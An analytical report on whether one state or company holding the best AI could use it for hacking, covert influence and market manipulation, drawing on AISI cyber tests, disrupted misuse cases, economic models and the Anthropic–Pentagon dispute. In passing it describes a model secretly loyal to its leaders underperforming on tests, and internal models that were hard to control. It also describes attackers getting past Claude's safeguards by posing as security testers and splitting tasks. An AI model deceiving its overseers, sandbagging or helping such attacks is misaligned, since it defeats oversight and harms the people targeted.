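# How a Single Power Could Use Advanced AI for Attack, Disinformation and Market Manipulation

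## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim is that a state or company with sole control of the most capable AI could use it to break into rivals' computer networks, sway their publics through hidden campaigns and distort their financial markets. Rivals without comparable AI could not respond in kind, so they would respond by other means, and the conflict would widen. As of December 2026, no state or company has such a monopoly, so the claim is mostly a forecast. The evidence for it comes from tests, misuse of ordinary AI products and economic models.

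A recent test illustrates the cyber part of the claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built and hardened a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test is good evidence that the models can break in, but the network had only automated protection and nobody watching it, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether they could do so unnoticed.

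OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a real case of the influence part of the claim. Operators in Russia ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that the operators used OpenAI's ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and script audio recordings, and that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

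Market manipulation is much older than AI. In the simplest case, which is an offence under European law, someone buys a share, praises it in the media without disclosing the purchase, and profits when the price rises. A single power could in principle use AI to praise the share through thousands of apparently unconnected voices, or use trading programs to create a false impression of demand.

### The actor and its tools

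Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. This includes unreleased models, because a developer can use a model before any customer sees it. A single power is one state or company acting alone with AI capabilities that its rivals lack.

Exclusive control means that only one actor can use AI of a given capability level. It ends if a rival trains a different model that is just as capable, even without stealing anything. It also ends if someone publishes an open-weight model of that level, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

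AISI ran the OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with attacks. Customers get the version with safeguards, so a company could sell a model worldwide and still keep for itself most of the model's value as a weapon.

A related but more ambitious claim is what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. On this view, AI systems at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress then compounds, so a small lead grows into one that nobody can close. The leader uses its lead to develop new weapons, including cyber weapons that could disable an opponent's ability to retaliate. It ends up with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

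The claim about attack, influence and markets assumes much less than the dominance doctrine does. It requires only a lead that lasts long enough to exploit, not superintelligence or a permanent lead. It can appeal even to people who reject the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues also describe a replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks but deny that it will let one actor prevail over all others. Some of them still worry about mass manipulation and extreme concentration of power.

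### Influence operations, disinformation, propaganda and persuasion

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but an influence operation can use almost entirely genuine material.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) contains a good example. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. People very likely working from Russia promoted it with ChatGPT-written posts and told the chatbot to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, much of it real scholarship, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The scholarship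 was mostly sound and lent respectability to a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, but the institute deceived readers about who had assembled it and why.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case at the other extreme, a network in Bangladesh that the AI company shut down. One man, rotating through 29 accounts on the company's Claude models, generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories in favour of a political party that had lost power. He wrote in his notes that "no one knows the news is fake". This is disinformation on any definition, because the content was false and he knew it.

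Propaganda is one-sided material that promotes a cause or a government. It need not be false, and its source need not be hidden. Anthropic found an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet using Claude to write screen captions and voiceover scripts, some of which aired, from newswire, intelligence-service and Defence Ministry material. Viewers of a state broadcaster can at least know whose broadcast they are watching. But propaganda can easily become part of an influence operation. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, another Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce stories that a network of channels then repeated, so that a single claim looked independently confirmed.

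Open persuasion involves no falsehood or disguise. Examples include a campaign advertisement with the candidate's name on it and a chatbot that tells its user which side it is arguing. A very persuasive AI could give its owner great influence this way without anyone breaking a rule about deception. An AI assistant that quietly favours its owner's interests is harder to classify, because users know whose product it is but not that it is serving those interests. It would probably count as a covert operation under OpenAI's definition, which covers attempts to sway opinion "without revealing the true identity or intentions" of those responsible.

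### Market manipulation

Market manipulation means distorting a price, or the information behind it, in order to profit or do harm. The legal versions are longer. Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) covers four kinds of conduct:

- trades or orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice;
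- trades or other activity that affect a price by means of deception or contrivance;
- spreading misleading information, rumours included, when the person knew or ought to have known that it was false;
- feeding false figures into a benchmark, a published reference value on which other contracts depend.

The regulation explicitly mentions algorithmic trading. Orders that overload the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell), or that start or worsen a trend, can count as manipulation whether a person or a program places them. The regulation is still in force, and the European Union last consolidated the text in June 2026.

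The basic legal test for manipulation does not require profit, so a state that wanted only to damage a rival's banks could commit the offence without earning anything. A company whose exclusive AI forecasts prices better than anyone else's may take a great deal of money from other investors by trading on the forecasts, but this would not be manipulation if it sent no false signal.

British regulators used to divide market manipulation into information-based, trade-based and other forms, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Market Manipulation*. The division is useful because the two main forms require different resources. Misleading investors takes roughly the skills of an influence operation, while moving a price by trading requires the manipulator to put capital at risk.

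### Asymmetric warfare

Asymmetric warfare is conflict between sides with very unequal means, in which at least one side, usually the weaker, avoids meeting the other on equal terms. GIS Reports' *The geopolitical costs of AI* traces the word "disinformation" to asymmetric warfare in the Stalin era, when the Soviet Union, poorer and militarily weaker than the United States, tried to compensate with covert operations and the manipulation of Western opinion.

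The claim about a single power reverses part of this, because the stronger side would have the covert tools, in a form its opponents could not match. The weaker side would still look for methods in which it was not outclassed, such as physical sabotage, economic retaliation or old-fashioned espionage. According to GIS Reports, German intelligence reports suggest that Moscow has used Telegram to recruit young people in Germany for arson and sabotage, a method that needs no advanced technology.

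### Misuse by a monopolist and misuse by anyone

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse covers deliberate harm by states, companies or individuals. Systemic risk covers threats that no single actor intended, including the concentration of power that comes with monopolised AI. The claim about a single power combines the two, because a monopoly might arise without anyone planning it, but its holder would have to choose to do harm with it.

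A simple way to tell monopoly misuse from general misuse is to imagine that the victim has the same AI. If the harm would largely disappear, because the victim could find the holes in its network first or spot the fake accounts, then it depended on the monopoly. Otherwise, it is general misuse. The two also need different remedies. A developer can ban a criminal's account, but bans don't help when the attacker is the developer or the government that controls it.

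Most documented cases are general misuse by this test. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were commercially available. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos classes except one case of distillation, in which someone illicitly trained another model on their outputs.

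One of the disrupted groups, whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, had gone after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. The same report describes criminals and an activist with stolen access keys running campaigns that Anthropic judges would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. If that is right, commercial AI has so far narrowed the gap between states and individuals, which is nearly the opposite of what the claim predicts. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* likewise presented the October influence cases as state exploitation of "widely available AI tools".

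This record is incomplete because OpenAI and Anthropic can report only what they catch on their own services. A state running its own model on its own computers would leave no trace there. So the predominance of commercial tools is good evidence about how most people misuse AI, but weak evidence about whether anyone is secretly using something better.

### The argument in four premises

The claim is easier to test in pieces. It needs four things to be true:

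1. Exclusivity: one actor can hold capabilities that its rivals lack for long enough to use them.
2. Effect: those capabilities give a large advantage in attack, influence or markets.
3. Usability: the holder can use them without detection, without effective countermeasures, and without losing more than it gains.
4. Escalation: targets that cannot answer in kind respond by other means, and the conflict widens.

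Each premise can be true while the others are false. A single power might have exclusive access to a useless capability, or everybody might have access to a devastating one. AISI expects that open-weight models may reach cyber capabilities comparable to the Astra models' in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. If so, the capabilities would still have their effect but would no longer be exclusive. Escalation does not require a working weapon, since states might act against a monopoly they only fear. For example, a proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on states sabotaging any rival's bid for AI dominance.

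The argument as a whole is also less likely to hold than any one of its premises. If each of the four premises were 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold would be about 24 per cent. In practice, the premises are probably not quite independent. For example, using a capability can reveal it and so shorten the time it stays exclusive.

All four also assume that the holder can control its own AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from an extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent systems. The assumption is less demanding for the narrower claim, because the AI need not be superintelligent. But an agent that ignored its operator's limits during a covert attack would still be a serious liability.

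The argument may hold in one domain and fail in another. The evidence for a large effect is already strong in cyber attack, at least against simulated networks that have automated protection but no security team responding. It is still unclear whether attackers could use AI effectively against alert defenders. DiResta (2026) observes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI increases the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it is uncertain whether those campaigns change public opinion. OpenAI's investigators said the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Exclusivity probably matters most in markets, because a trading advantage tends to shrink once competitors have it too.

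## Whether one state or company can have the best AI to itself

Whoever trains the best model has a lead until a rival catches up. The lead proves little by itself, because somebody is always ahead and the margin may be only a few weeks.

A lead in AI becomes a monopoly only if it lasts as long as the holder needs. Until then, the holder has to stop rivals from training a comparable model, buying access to one, stealing the leading model's weights or training their own model on its outputs (distillation). How long the holder needs depends on what it wants to do. Copying a rival's research archive might take a weekend, whereas shifting a country's politics might take years, so a three-month lead could be long enough for the theft but not for the political campaign.

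To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the holder would also have to turn better AI into weapons, wealth or control that no rival could resist, and do so before rivals caught up or struck back. A rival with nuclear missiles could strike back without any AI.

### The case that one actor could pull away

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) contains a detailed argument that one group could have the best AI to itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask how a small group could use AI to seize power in its own country, and they name three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, who would no longer need soldiers and officials capable of refusing an order. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. These two matter mainly once governments and armies have deployed AI widely. The third, exclusive access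 to the strongest capabilities, does not depend on wide deployment, and it would help in an attack on a foreign target as much as in a coup.

The argument that one state or company could have the best AI to itself starts with cost. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Serving one more customer costs very little. Industries with this cost structure tend towards natural monopoly, in which one large firm can undercut several smaller ones. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Forethought expected the number of frontier developers to shrink.

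Cost has not obviously left the best AI to one company. In late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that ranked between Anthropic's leading public model and the best Chinese one on a widely used index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Costs may still force some companies out, but so far several very rich ones can afford them.

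The argument therefore depends heavily on the next step, the compounding of AI research, which the dominance doctrine also relies on. Competitors who automated their research slightly later might not catch up, even with money and talent, because the leader's automated researchers would be improving too.

Governments could also create a monopoly by decree. A state might merge the country's AI projects into one to keep powerful models away from terrorists and foreign rivals, or to pool its chips. Forethought notes that a US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and thinks centralisation could give the merged project a lead of many years. A merger would remove domestic competitors, but foreign ones would remain and might be alarmed by it. Once ahead, the leader could extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging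 their projects.

The last part of the argument concerns who inside the leading project can use the models. When Forethought wrote, many employees could use "helpful-only" versions, which have few safety restrictions, and the public got a more restricted version months later. Forethought expects companies to withhold the strongest hacking, persuasion and weapons-research abilities from the public for a long time, and possibly from most of their own staff. A chief executive could still demand full access in the name of productivity, and a head of state in the name of national security. If AI had replaced the human researchers, very few people would know what the models could do. The leaders could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

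All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025. The argument is a chain of plausible steps, and automated research is the step that would turn an ordinary lead into one rivals could not close.

### Chips

Hardware could preserve a lead in AI for longer than software can. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them as a file, but chip factories and data centres take years to build. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Weights are also of limited use without chips to run them on, so a state that can run a million copies of a model has an advantage over one that can run only ten thousand copies of the same model.

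The most sought-after AI chips come from one American company, Nvidia, and US export controls restrict who may have them. Chinese developers have been getting around the controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce has tightened the rules on such rentals, and that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly delayed its releases as a result. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is moving to Huawei chips.

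This concentration helps a state more than it helps an AI company. The US government can slow down Chinese laboratories by controlling Nvidia's exports, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can use Nvidia to slow down the other. To get exclusive control of frontier AI, a company would have to outbid equally determined American buyers for years.

### Whether leads grow or fade

The opposing view is that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In this view, rivals invest, imitate and move resources to where the returns are, so a lead erodes and the only real uncertainty is how fast. Sytsma describes both views and builds a model to find the conditions under which each would be right.

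The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. In its simplest version, where chips are plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, two quantities matter once the leader's initial head start is over. *T* is the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI and *D* is the gap in how widely they have deployed it. They change over time as follows:

- yearly change in *T* = *a* × *T* + *b* × *D*
- yearly change in *D* = *c* × *T* + *d* × *D*

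The number *a* matters most. If it is negative, imitation shrinks the technology gap. At −0.14, with no other effects, the gap halves in about five years. If *a* is positive, better AI speeds up further improvement and the gap widens on its own. The number *b* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI at scale, *c* how much better AI encourages wider use, and *d*, which is always negative in Sytsma's simulations, how quickly deployment gaps close.

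The leader's advantage fades if *a* + *d* is below zero and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*. The second condition always fails when *a* is positive. One of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, a "scaling wall", sets *a* and *d* at −0.25, *b* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.1. Then *a* × *d* is 0.0625 and *b* × *c* is 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, the "development flywheel", *a* and *d* are −0.2, so imitation is still fast, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. Then *a* × *d* is 0.04 and *b* × *c* is 0.81, so the gap grows. A lead can become permanent without any explosion in AI research if the leader learns enough from its customers.

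Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap between leader and follower faded in only 20 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the set-up. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and *a* was positive in 96 per cent of those runs.

These shares should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. In the remaining runs, the gap faded a little more than half the time. The simulations therefore do little to settle the disagreement over whether AI research will feed on itself. Extending the head start from 3 months to 24 barely changed the share of runs in which the gap faded, but it made the growing gaps more extreme.

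The model is also a limited guide to attack, influence and markets, because it assumes AI that can do any work a human can and because it measures income. A bloc with only a slightly larger economy could still hold a dangerous hacking tool for six months.

### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on diffusion is how long a capability takes to become available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

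Kimi's lag was 64 days when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. So a range is probably more useful than a single number. Several flagship open-weight releases since 2024 arrived roughly two to six months after the closed models they matched.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score on Epoch AI's cyber index that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested slightly older models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most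 of 2025. The two sets of tests differ too much to tell whether the gap has since widened. Tom's Hardware suggests that the overall gap might grow to nine months because of the chip rules and because American companies have made distillation harder.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight gap roughly measures the US lead over China. The lead of one American company over the next is likely to be smaller. This suggests that a state has a better chance of exclusive control than a company does, but that even a state would keep it only for months.

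Falling prices further shorten the useful life of a monopoly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate holds steady, a job that costs the leader $1,000 today would cost about $530 after three months, $280 after six months and $77 after a year. A rival who gets the capability three months late would therefore pay about half of what the leader first paid.

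Falling prices only erode a monopoly on a fixed capability. The leader benefits from them too, and by the time its rivals can afford today's best model, it will have moved on to a better one. It will therefore always have some exclusive capability, though which one will change every few months. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly defenders can prepare. If they can prepare for a new capability within weeks, a three-month lead gives the leader little advantage. If they need years, rivals' access to the same model may not help the defenders much.

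### The models nobody outside has used

All of these measurements count from the day a closed model becomes public, but Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose that a leading company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, that an open-weight model matches it three months after release, and that the open model's developer had already used its own model privately for one month. The measured gap would be three months, but the leader would have been ahead of that developer by six months and of everyone else by seven. These periods of private use are invented for illustration, since companies seldom publish the real ones.

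Public tests may also understate how far behind the followers are. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models roughly four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately restrict their strongest cyber models to approved partners, so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to 13 large American companies in a programme called Project Glasswing, and barred Chinese firms. According to a summary of a paper reproduced by Mediafax, the 13 companies then disclosed about 120 per cent more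 security flaws than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would predict. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40 per cent. Some of the difference may reflect which companies Anthropic chose. Even the lower figure suggests that a few months of privileged access help, at least for defence.

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been hard to control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the report is right, public comparisons may seriously understate the American companies' lead over everyone else. The report is weaker evidence that one state or company could have the best AI to itself, because two competing companies have such models and a model that its own developer struggles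 to control would be an unreliable weapon.

### Company or government

A company trains the model, but a government has jurisdiction over the company, so it is unclear which would be the single power. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, shows that their aims can differ.

The US military was already using Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to lift its restrictions on using them for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains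 that this let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one.

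The rulings differed mostly because the laws are worded differently. The law before the California court concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the appeals court applied, covers interference by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority decided that this law did not require hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting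 judge thought that this law, like the other, required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The surviving designation remains in force.

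So far the government has not been able to make Anthropic drop its restrictions, and Anthropic has not been able to make the government accept them. Each could bear the consequences of walking away. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul reports that it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. The military could turn to other American developers with comparable models.

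If one company were the only supplier of the best AI, a government that excluded it would weaken itself. The government would therefore have a strong motive to take over the company or force it to cooperate. I expect the government would win in most countries, since it has the police, the courts and control over exports.

Even then, the company would keep one kind of control, because it would know better than anyone how it had trained the model. If its leaders had secretly trained the model to be loyal to them, the government might wrongly believe that it controlled the model.

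### Sharing access, and the danger in it

Forethought proposes remedies for both possibilities. Developers should share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has them alone. Outside auditors should check for secret loyalties by examining the models, training data and training code. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that a leader rising to power could remove many of these protections, but argues that one side acting alone could not remove some of them, such as terms of service that the software enforces.

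An auditor whose own AI is nearly as good as the developer's has a fair chance of finding a hidden loyalty in the developer's AI. If one developer is far ahead, audits are more necessary, but nobody else may have the skill to do them. Buying from several suppliers also protects less than it seems to if the government drops any supplier that insists on limits, because the remaining suppliers will all have accepted the same terms.

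The main objection to sharing the best AI is that it spreads dangerous abilities, especially when the weights are published, because nobody can recall them. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but also notes that users can run these models privately and no provider can shut them down. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Publishing the best model's weights would end a monopoly, but it would also give the model to every criminal with enough computing power to run it.

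Supervised access for a few vetted bodies carries much less of this risk, because the developer can monitor use and withdraw permission, though each additional user gives thieves another target. Project Glasswing is roughly this kind of arrangement. It also shows a gap in Forethought's remedies, which aim to prevent a domestic coup. Thirteen American companies with access to a model can monitor its developer and one another, but a Chinese company barred from using the model is no better off than if one American company had kept it.

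## Cyber attack as an exclusive capability

Researchers can measure AI's offensive power more directly in cyber attacks than in influence operations or market manipulation. They can build a fake company network and test whether a model can break into it, without harming anyone.

Offensive capability means the ability to get into other people's computer systems without permission and steal, alter or destroy what is there. Most attacks depend on flaws, mistakes in software that let an outsider do something its makers never intended. Finding a new flaw has usually taken a rare specialist, but a model can search code for flaws around the clock. One flaw seldom gives an attacker control of a whole network, so attackers have to chain many steps together, and recent models can do this for hours on their own. A skilled person can attack only a few targets at a time, while a model's owner can run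 as many copies as the owner's chips allow.

In a real operation, the attacker also has to get a first foothold, stay hidden from defenders and know what to do with the access. Tests provide much less evidence about those parts.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

In April 2026, the best model could only sometimes take over a small, badly defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. Its designers built in the weaknesses and arranged them into a 32-step attack, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty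 for setting off alarms.

The following month, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer Mythos was really ahead.

Zero Energy, the network that the two Astra models defeated in December, was much harder. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A security company, SpecterOps, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research computers with no login credentials, no internet access and no hint of a route. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, an approach AISI had not seen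 in its earlier networks.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement since April is far too large to be luck, but twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

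AISI's caveats matter more than the sample size. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models ran without their cyber safeguards. The router error also let them reach internal services that they should have had to hack their way to first, so the test is best read as a measure of what the models can do once they are partly inside a network. AISI also plans to test attacks that start from outside. The network lacked some recent software updates and one of Windows' standard protections, and unlike most company networks, it used no cloud services.

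The missing security team is probably the biggest gap, since people watching the network might have cut off the affected machines long before the fifteenth hour. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own.

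The price makes even a low success rate worrying. At $168 a run, attacks on a thousand networks would cost $168,000 in model use. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, each success would cost about $17,000, which is little for a state or a large criminal group. However, any of the failed attempts might alert a defender and expose the attacker's methods.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of the easy challenges and 17 per cent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A single power that wanted to break into a rival's best-protected systems would probably need a better model than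 GPT-6 Astra, or skilled people working alongside it.

The safeguards that AISI switched off are strong but imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests when users tried to trick it, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still gets through, but OpenAI may notice a customer who keeps trying.

### A Chinese operation that used an American model

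Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is probably the fullest public account of a state-linked attack run largely by AI. In September 2025, the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

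The operators chose the targets and gave the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told it they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People decided when to move from scouting systems to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

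Claude's hacking was unreliable. Its results included passwords that did not work and public information labeled as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it produced.

Outsiders doubted parts of this account. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025), a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. Murray also found the low success rate underwhelming. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes similar disagreement about how autonomous the operation was.

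The criticism weakens the 80 to 90 per cent figure most. Anthropic calculated it from its own records, which nobody else can inspect, and the model's share of the work is a poor measure of its importance when people made the decisions that mattered. It is easier to believe the basic story that a capable group got a commercial model to do much of the hacking work, and Murray did not find it surprising. The evidence that models are unreliable may already be out of date, since the Astra models broke into Zero Energy repeatedly without anyone checking their work.

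GTG-1002 had to trick Claude, a model it didn't own, and it lost its accounts when Anthropic noticed. A state that owned the model would face neither problem, so the same group could have done more with a model of its own. However, the case is weak evidence of how much a monopoly would help an attacker, because the group's victims could buy Claude Code too.

### Who got to use Claude Mythos Preview

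For a few weeks in early 2026, one company apparently had a hacking tool that its rivals lacked. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had used its Mythos Preview model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

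Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and asked its partners to share what they learned where they could.

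US government agencies also asked to use the model, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Decoder notes that by the end of April the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was among the roughly 50 organisations with access.

The White House then objected on security grounds to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to around 120. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that officials also feared Anthropic had too little computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*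 (2026).

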